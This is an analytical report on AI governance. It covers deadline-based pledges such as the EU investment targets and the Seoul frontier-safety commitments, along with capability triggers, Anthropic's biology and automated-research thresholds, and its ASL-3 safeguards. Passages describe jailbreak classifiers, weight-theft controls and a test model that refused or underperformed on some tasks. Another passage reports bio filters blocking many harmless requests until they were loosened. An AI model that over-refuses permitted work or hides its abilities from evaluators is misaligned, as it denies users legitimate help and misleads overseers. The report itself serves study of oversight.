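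The difficulty of a task seems to have mattered more than whether it had a date, so these two orders don't show that one administration was simply better at meeting deadlines. Agencies already knew how to do most of Biden's tasks. Trump's tasks required new legal arguments that could survive in court, and Axios called them tough assignments on a tight timeline. The White House finished its undated recommendation soon after agencies missed the March deadline, probably because it needed only four pages of priorities and no legal theory.

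### National plans for investment and adoption

The EU's AI plans are the closest parallel in AI policy to the Lisbon Strategy, since both have common targets and national plans but no penalties. In 2018 the Commission and the member countries aimed for at least €20 billion of public and private AI investment by the end of 2020, and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, reviewed this effort and found that the investment targets were vague and had not changed since 2018, although AI had changed a great deal. The Commission had no proper system for monitoring what the investments achieved, and its coordination with national governments had had little effect. The Commission did increase spending on AI research from the EU budget, as it had planned, but this attracted little additional private money. The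 gap in AI investment between the EU and the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

These findings match what happened with Lisbon's 3% research target. The Commission took the steps it controlled, but companies did not follow. No country had promised a particular share of the €20 billion, so none could be said to have fallen short.

A 2022 EU decision set a target for at least 75% of companies to use at least one of AI, cloud computing and big data analysis by 2030. On a literal reading, a company that only rents cloud storage could count, and more than half of companies already used at least one of the three technologies in 2023. The Commission also compares the adoption of each technology separately with the 75% figure, which is a much harder test for AI.

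According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 8% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. To reach 75% by 2030, the share would have to rise by 11 percentage points a year:

(75 − 20) ÷ 5 = 11

The share of companies using AI rose by 6.5 percentage points in the latest year. At that pace, about 52% would use it in 2030, well short of the target. In 2024, the Commission projected from earlier trends that only 17% would do so by 2030, a level that companies passed five years early.

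The target explains little of this increase. Adoption barely changed between 2021 and 2023, when the target was already planned or in place, and jumped once useful chatbots and writing tools were widely available. Companies outside the EU took up AI in the same years. In 2025, 42% of Danish companies used AI, compared with only about 5% of Romanian ones, although both countries had the same target and deadline. As with employment under Lisbon, national conditions seem to matter much more than the date. The survey is also a poor measure of the quality of adoption, because it counts a company that uses one AI tool to draft emails the same as one that has rebuilt its factory around AI.

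The Commission added more dates in April 2025 with its AI Continent Action Plan. *EU AI Continent Plan*, an analysis published soon afterwards, praised the plan for naming responsible bodies and giving timelines, but found its measurable targets less clear. It said that critics had called earlier EU plans "wish lists", and that one of them, on recycling and waste, was so vague that officials could claim progress even when there was almost none.

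Four of the dated actions in the analysis provide a small test of whether target dates are met. The Commission launched a pilot programme for AI in science in November 2025, ahead of its 2026 deadline. It opened a help desk for companies covered by the AI Act in October 2025, three months late. It planned to open the official call for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, by the end of 2025 but missed that date. Lawmakers moved the deadline for governments to set up testing schemes for AI systems from August 2026 to August 2027. The Commission could largely deliver the first two actions alone, while the others depended on investors, 27 governments or a change in EU law.

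The plan's largest figure, €200 billion of investment, is harder to check. The Commission meant most of it to come from private investors, who made no legal commitment to the EU, and companies were already planning to spend heavily on computing. An evaluator would have to work out which investments were made because of the plan.

The United States published a national plan in July 2025 with 103 recommendations but few dates. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by 27 August 2026 agencies had completed seven recommendations, partly carried out 54 and had another nine in progress. The think tank could not verify progress on the remaining 33. It counted a public document or programme as completion, so even the seven completed recommendations may not have changed anything outside government.

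The Commerce Department received 78 applications for its programme to promote exports of American AI, but it had not publicly chosen any. The Energy Department selected federal sites for data centres, but nobody had finished building one there under the plan. By contrast, a government centre published several evaluations of Chinese AI models, which are useful in themselves even if no one can yet tell whether agencies act on them.

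The Wilson Center concluded that agencies did best where they only had to issue a document. The same was true under Biden's order, which set many dates. Undated plans may therefore also produce many documents, and a deadline may affect when documents are issued more than what results from them.

### The Seoul pledges and the rush before Paris

Sixteen AI companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at the summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework was to explain when a model's risks would be intolerable and how the company would keep them below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

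Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before they signed. The South Korean company Naver followed in the summer of 2024. None of the other twelve published until the last eight days, when six did: Meta on 3 February; G42, Cohere and Microsoft later that week; and Amazon and xAI on the final day, 10 February. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI had not published by then.

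Ten of the sixteen companies therefore published on time. Three of them had published a framework in the eight months before the pledge. At that pace, about three more would have done so in the nearly nine months before Paris, but seven did. These numbers are too small to prove much, though the pace might have slowed without the deadline, since the keenest companies had probably published first. The rush in the final week is better evidence that the deadline had an effect. Approvals of new drugs bunch before a deadline in the same way. Six companies, five in North America and one in Abu Dhabi, finished in the same eight days, and it is hard to think of another reason why they would.

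The pressure to publish did not last beyond the summit. By the summit, four more companies had signed: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. They were the ten signatories that had met the deadline, plus Magic and NVIDIA. The review still listed no framework from any of the six original signatories that had missed it.

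METR recorded which of nine elements each of the twelve frameworks contains. All twelve, including those from the last week, describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a way to update the policy. The other six elements vary by framework.

| Element | Five frameworks published by the end of 2024 | Six published on 3–10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 4 | 5 |
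| Protection of model weights | 4 | 6 |
| Conditions for stopping release | 4 | 5 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 4 | 3 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 3 | 4 |
| A schedule for testing | 5 | 4 |

The earlier frameworks contain 87% of the nine elements and the last-minute ones 83%, which is almost no difference. But METR used the versions in force in December 2025, and some companies had revised theirs by then. The table also shows only whether an element is present. Cohere's framework covers matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs more than catastrophic risks, and xAI's lists procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to very little. The clearest gap is in conditions for stopping development, which only half of the last-minute group included, although the pledge specifically mentioned not developing a model.

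Reviewers at the time were stricter. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' promises, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. They included Meta and xAI, which had both published something on time, so a company could meet the deadline without keeping the pledge. The group also found the risk thresholds vague across the industry, including at OpenAI and Microsoft.

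xAI had published only a draft, with a plan to release a revised version within three months. It missed that date as well and published the final version in August 2025. Neither xAI nor the companies that published nothing paid any direct price beyond bad grades and some critical news stories. That was apparently enough pressure to make most large developers publish a document, but not to make every signatory do so or to settle what the document would say.

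The pledge may also have made safety frameworks normal enough for governments to require them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. But lawmakers could also draw on frameworks that existed before the Seoul summit, so the summit deserves only part of the credit.

### The undated White House pledges

The Seoul pledge had a predecessor in July 2023, when seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House said the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments "immediately", but set no deadline for completing them.

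In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 and gave a company a point for each question where they found enough. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

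Comparing this 53% with the 62.5% of companies that published a framework on time after Seoul gives only weak evidence that dates help, most obviously because the two figures measure different things. A company could count toward the Seoul figure by publishing one document, while the White House score covered actions ranging from watermarks to research on climate change. Scoring the content of the Seoul frameworks as strictly might well give a figure below 53%, since ten of the sixteen companies fell short on at least one part.

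The White House scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security has reasons not to describe it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some signatories didn't develop models at all, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the assessment period. The search also covered actions from the start of 2023, so a company could get credit for actions it took before making the pledge.

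The type of company seems to explain much of both results. The six highest scorers on the White House pledges were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, and all six published a framework by the Seoul deadline. Large developers have safety staff, lawyers and a reputation to protect, so they may keep more of their promises with or without a date.

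A fairer test would compare similar companies given the same task, with a deadline for only some of them, but nobody has run one. A date would at least have made the White House pledges easier to judge, because reviewers would have known when to look. Wang and colleagues suggest, among other improvements, that each company report six months after a pledge on what it did for each commitment and whether it would have done so anyway. A reporting deadline like this would be useful even for promises with no end point, such as good security.

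### A campaign's date for international red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on bans on certain AI uses and behaviours, with strong enforcement. Suggested examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without human approval.

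Governments had announced no such agreement by early December 2026, less than four weeks before the target date. They had not promised to reach one. The call attracted attention and gave campaigners a common demand, but no ministry had to report on its progress and no negotiations had to finish by that date.

Campaign dates can work. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. Campaigners had pressed for the ban for years, but the date came from a government ready to host the talks, and the countries involved already had a fairly precise idea of what they wanted to prohibit.

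The countries negotiating the landmine ban could also go ahead without the United States, Russia and China, none of which signed. Countries that gave up their mines still protected their own people and made the weapon less acceptable elsewhere. An agreement on AI red lines would achieve much less without the United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models, and a campaign's choice of 2026 as a target date did not oblige either country to negotiate.

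## Choosing a capability trigger and measuring when it is reached

The campaign's target date for agreeing on red lines, 31 December 2026, will pass whether or not governments have agreed on any. A capability trigger has no fixed date, so whoever writes one must decide how to tell when a model has reached it. The writer has to name a harm and the ability that would make it possible, choose a test, set a threshold, leave a margin for abilities the test misses, and decide how often to retest.

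Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons, is a useful example of these steps. The lower of the company's two weapons thresholds, CB-1, covers help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and the company has applied the safeguards for that level to its leading models since May 2025. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic decided at least four times that a new model had not reached CB-2.

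### Naming the harm and the ability

A harm needs to be large enough to justify costly safeguards. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also wanted threats that are hard to guard against, because if a cheap fix exists, a developer can apply it as soon as the risk seems plausible. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, since banks could improve their defences after the first incidents, before losses became enormous, whereas a pandemic leaves much less time to adapt.

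Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could help cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

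This wording excludes a model that only speeds up a specialist already on the team. An earlier version covered AI that could "significantly help" such teams, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks substitution is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. The new wording gives testers something more concrete to compare a model with. It also sets a higher threshold, which suits a company that would rather not declare one crossed.

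The ability also needs a baseline, meaning what people could do without the model. Anthropic compares its models with a world in which the best AI dates from 2023. In the frameworks that METR compiled in December 2025, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021 for its threshold on known weapons, and Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline shows how much small improvements add up to. If each of ten successive models gives 15% more help than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the tenth model gives about four times as much help as the model that came before the first.

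### Choosing the tests

Karnofsky suggests starting with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For a known weapon, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Researchers can then design tests that are easier to run and that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval. Once a model passes these tests, the testers need a harder one.

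In September 2026 Anthropic published its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its most capable model. It offers Mythos models to vetted biology and cybersecurity users and sells the same models with stronger safeguards as Claude Fable. These tests bore most directly on the novel-weapons threshold:

| Test | Level that Anthropic considered notable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts develop weapons scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | None stated; 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert | Biologists' median was 2; chemists gave 3, 3 and 0 |
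| Five teams, each with a PhD biologist and an AI specialist, plan a defence against an engineered crop disease in 16 hours | None stated | Graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' |
| The model predicts how well RNA sequences work and designs better ones | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Passed on both tasks |
| The model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model used alone | Passed |

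The model passed both automated tests, but Anthropic regards them as necessary but not sufficient, because a weapons team would need much more than good sequence predictions. The decision rested mainly on experts' accounts of working with the model. They found that it rarely had original ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. Its plans were also optimistic until someone challenged them, and it made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch.

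The crop exercise provides some evidence for the opposite conclusion. The strongest team of generalists beat a specialist team on every measure, and Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This is close to the substitution the threshold describes. But the exercise involved only five teams, and they wrote plans to protect a crop, so it is weak evidence about whether a model could replace a weapons specialist.

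An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic's decision but criticises its reliance on what may have been fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also suspect that the RNA test understated the model's ability, because a larger budget might have improved its score. The model could use a million tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes), which cost about $50, while the reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources.

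Another approach is to combine the results of many tests into one index, as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*. An index makes a trend easy to see. But the average can rise while a model still cannot do a step that making a weapon requires, so an index works better as a warning than as proof that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Setting the level, the margin and the interval

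Anthropic states levels for its automated tests but not for the overall decision. It admits in its policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A company could set an exact rule, such as treating the novel-weapons threshold as reached once half of a panel of 20 experts rate a model's help at 4. Such a rule would quickly become outdated, and a company could train its models to do well or badly on the test. But without an exact rule, outsiders cannot predict the decision or show that the company got it wrong.

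The level at which a company starts to prepare should be lower than the level it fears. Testers may not get a model's best performance, models improve between tests, and safeguards take time to build. For an ability measured on a 100-point scale, a simple rule would be:

warning level = dangerous level − points missed by testers − monthly gain × (months between tests + months to prepare)

Suppose a model is dangerous once it scores 80 points on a test, better prompting would add 5 points, models gain 2 points a month, tests are run every three months, and safeguards take four months to build (all invented figures). The warning level is then 80 − 5 − 2 × (3 + 4) = 61. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the warning level falls to 47, and a company still waiting for 61 would prepare too late. The rule also assumes steady progress, so it gives little protection against a sudden jump.

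Anthropic tests versions of its models without their usual safeguards, so that refusals do not hide abilities. This only partly worked with Mythos 5.1, because the version without safeguards still refused or underperformed on a few tasks. Anthropic also suspected that some weaknesses were worse in that version than in the finished model. The company said its confidence in the result was modestly lower because the experts had judged that version.

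The company now publishes a full risk report every three to six months and an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it uses such a model only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Because the 30 days start with the company's own determination, the rule does not limit detection lag, the time between a model gaining an ability and the responsible body accepting that it has.

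### When tests can no longer show that risk is low

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that biology had entered a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, since a person who can get correct answers about viruses may still fail in a laboratory.

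The September results for the lower threshold, on known weapons, show the same problem. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considered any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of about 0.22. But in a test of whether it could design viral DNA that gets past the screening at companies that make DNA to order, it met every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that this last test is a good indicator of whether a design would work, and plans to drop it. Anthropic concluded that the model "may" have crossed the threshold and treated it as if it had.

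The obvious remedy is to watch novices work in a real laboratory, as Hong and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted tasks that stood in for the main steps of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

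This is some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, but less than it seems. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. Because so few people finished the core set, the trial would have needed about 640 participants, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

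The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and its results were published in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. By then, developers had moved on to newer models than the ones tested. Anthropic reported the same problem with a laboratory trial it had supported. Recruiting four times as many people would give a clearer answer but would probably take longer.

Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping a trial running and giving each new group of participants the latest model. They could also check the quick tests against laboratory results. If people's success in the laboratory rose with a model's test score, a developer could use the score to estimate the risk from a new model within days. Establishing that relationship would take trials on several generations of models, and it might not hold when a model gained a new kind of skill.

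### The biology decisions of 2026

The closest call that Anthropic acknowledged came in June, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believed that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. In September it found only modest gains in Mythos 5.1, and later that month Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported little change from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged both models to be below the threshold because they still had several of the weaknesses it had previously considered disqualifying.

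On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and made the same decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results. In a 16-hour exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

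The estimated time saved was nearly double that for a model released less than two months earlier, but feasibility remained poor. A trigger based on time saved might well have been reached. Feasibility is closer to what the threshold describes, so Anthropic had good reason to give it more weight, but it had not said beforehand how much weight it would give each measure.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these releases in detail, agreed with the decision. But he complained that nobody knew "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He also expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

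Anthropic's own findings partly support this doubt. Better prompting and software partly corrected Mythos 5.1's failures, although the model still lacked new ideas and some knowledge. Further improvements of this kind could come after a release, when there is no new model to prompt another round of tests. Comparing each model with the last also works best when progress is gradual. If a model suddenly stopped making the mistakes that had ruled out its predecessors, experts might notice during testing, but earlier scores would have given little warning.

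### Training compute as a trigger

Using training compute as the trigger avoids these arguments because a developer can count it, and can even estimate it before training begins. The EU's threshold is still 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model using the same 10^26 threshold as President Biden's revoked executive order.

Compute has become a poor guide to which models are most capable. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. He said better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability. A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations could therefore miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

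A fixed compute threshold also gets weaker over time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model that used 10^26 operations would fall as follows:

after one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

after two years: 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

After about 15 months, training an equally capable model would take less compute than even the EU's threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but the rules would then cover many smaller developers, including some whose models are harmless. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

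Outsiders may also struggle to verify how much compute a model used. Kaplan said that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models were usually too high. A regulator would therefore need the company's records. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and it can still serve as a first screen for which models to test.

### Incidents and AI's share of research

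A real incident can settle a question that tests leave open. A trigger for pandemic risk would have to rely on attempts and near misses, because waiting for a pandemic would be too late. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This suggests that some trained people may be trying to misuse the models, but it does not show that the model would have made the difference between failure and success.

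Incident counts also depend on how hard a developer looks. A developer with good monitoring will find more attempts than one with none, so a trigger based on the count would penalise the careful developer. A serious attempt is better used as a reason to retest a model at once than as proof that the model has crossed a threshold.

The share of AI research done by AI matters because if AI speeds up its own development, all the other dangerous abilities may arrive sooner. But the share is a weak measure of that speedup, because researchers also need computing time for experiments and good ideas about which to run. The Next Web reported that Claude already writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, yet the company said in August that its research was not yet twice as fast.

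Anthropic's policy therefore defines its threshold for automated research by results. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if overall AI progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the main cause. If methods and computing power together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

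This trigger is precisely defined, but by November people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August risk report listed the acceleration as just below two but described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in its fuller study that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

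Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz accepted the biology decision on Mythos 5.2 but rejected the decision that this threshold had not been crossed.

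An estimate of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with being either below or above a threshold of two, so the policy needs to specify how sure the company must be. It could count the threshold as crossed when the best estimate reaches two, or when the company can no longer rule out two, which would happen much earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November, so if the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the public did not learn that this was plausible until at least 16 weeks afterwards.

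### Acting before the answer is certain

Setting triggers early can allow for detection lag. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to define at least one measurable risk level that their model has not yet reached, so that there is always another trigger ahead. Early triggers will produce false alarms, and a company that sees several may start to ignore them. That is a reason to attach modest duties, such as more frequent tests, to early triggers and more demanding duties to later ones.

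A company can also act as if a model has crossed a threshold when it cannot tell. If p is the chance that the model has crossed it, precaution is worthwhile when:

p × cost of missing a crossing > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If missing a crossing would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once p exceeds 10%. The ratio could be far higher for a possible pandemic, so even a small p may justify safeguards. Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion without the formula, arguing that once a model does well on the hardest practical test, developers should assume it may well have the dangerous ability.

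Anthropic took this approach with both biology thresholds. It treated its models as having crossed the lower one, and it restricted more kinds of advanced biology on Mythos 5 and 5.1 even though it judged that neither had crossed the higher one. The safeguards therefore depended less on whether Anthropic judged that a model had crossed a threshold than they would under a strict if-then rule.

Precautionary filters also block legitimate requests. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests in August 2026 because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The company still barred sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. For example, if 20 of every million biology questions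 were dangerous and a filter wrongly blocked 1% of the rest (invented figures), it would stop about 10,000 harmless questions to catch at most 20 dangerous ones.

A question's content may not reveal its purpose either. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom. A poisoner might ask similar questions, and a skilled one would present them as medical research. Vetting users helps, which is why Anthropic gives approved organisations access to Mythos, but small laboratories may struggle to get approval.

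Precaution also persuades fewer outsiders than a clear result would. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and rivals to act, but it found that its uncertainty made its case weak. A company can add safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, but a competitor may reasonably ask for better evidence before adopting the same ones.

Outside testers can have less to gain from a low score than the developer does. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For biology, the outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of that model before its release, although SecureBio had examined one of the company's risk reports. The reviewers thought this was a serious gap because so much of the decision depended on personal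 judgment.

Independent evaluators cannot remove the uncertainty in the tests, as METR's wide range for the speed of research shows. Readers also may not be able to check the evaluators' reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

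### Writing triggers into law

Lawmakers have mostly left the choice of capability triggers to companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it does not set the thresholds. This lets developers update their tests quickly, and it also lets two companies set different thresholds for the same danger.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put the triggers in the law itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. If so, the precursor traits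 would work more like a ban with a start date than a trigger, because some models would already have those traits when the law took effect.

In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. To enforce it, a court would need a definition of that ability and a way to measure it. If lawmakers borrowed Anthropic's test of doubled progress, a prosecutor would have to prove that progress had doubled. METR had extensive access to the company's private data and could only place the multiple between 1.3 and 3. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by naming the dangerous ability in the statute and having a regulator choose the tests, revise them as models improve, and state how much evidence is enough.

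## Checking whether companies act when a trigger is reached

Anthropic has used capability triggers since September 2023, longer than any other AI developer, and has published a lot about the results. Its first policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models at the time needed only ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. The stricter ASL-3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause that had backed the policy.

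### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. However, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, which it could no longer do for Opus 4. Anthropic had anticipated this and, according to the same report, began work on the new safeguards while its newest model at the time still did not need them.

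The main safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read a user's requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of content about weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. They are meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", tricks that repeatedly get past a model's defences, because someone building a weapon needs a long series of answers. They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also began paying outsiders to find jailbreaks and uses new ones to train better classifiers.

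Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. These include requiring two people to approve any access to the weights and allowing staff computers to run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and only 5 gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed (invented figures), a thief would need 200 days to copy them.

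Anthropic had these safeguards in place before Opus 4 went on sale, as it should have. There is also fairly good evidence that the trigger caused the work. In October 2024, seven months before the release, Anthropic published a plan for ASL-3 with much the same classifiers, monitoring and rapid response to jailbreaks. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes it would not have achieved such strong protection against jailbreaks without a policy very like this one. The classifiers required work from many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to build them into the product and keep their running costs low, and other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked. A public promise backed by the company's leaders gave all these teams a reason to cooperate.

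Karnofsky is describing his own employer and a policy he helped to invent, but he is less positive about the security work. He thinks the trigger led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures for protecting weights, perhaps instead of duller improvements that would have made the company safer against many kinds of attack. He is also unsure whether the protection against jailbreaks was worth all the effort. A trigger can get a company to take the measures its policy specifies, but those may be the wrong measures.

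### What Anthropic loosened beforehand

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Critics pointed out that the new exclusion might cover any employee with access to the systems that process the weights, and that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had that access.

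Karnofsky's later account partly supports both sides. He thinks stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available, which is a fair reason to change the standard. But he also thinks Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard without measures such as the limit on outgoing data. If so, the company did more than the revised standard required because people were still working towards a stricter reading.

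Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, which was meant to ensure that there would always be a plan for the next stage. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) found that the company had not defined ASL-4 when it released Opus 4. Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did state the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. The original promise had also covered tests to warn of those capabilities, and the current policy did not include them. Anthropic's public list of revisions did not mention the change, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page did.

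### How the promise to pause disappeared

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the policy’s escape clause widened with each major version.

| Version | If the required safeguards are not ready | When Anthropic may do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
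| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
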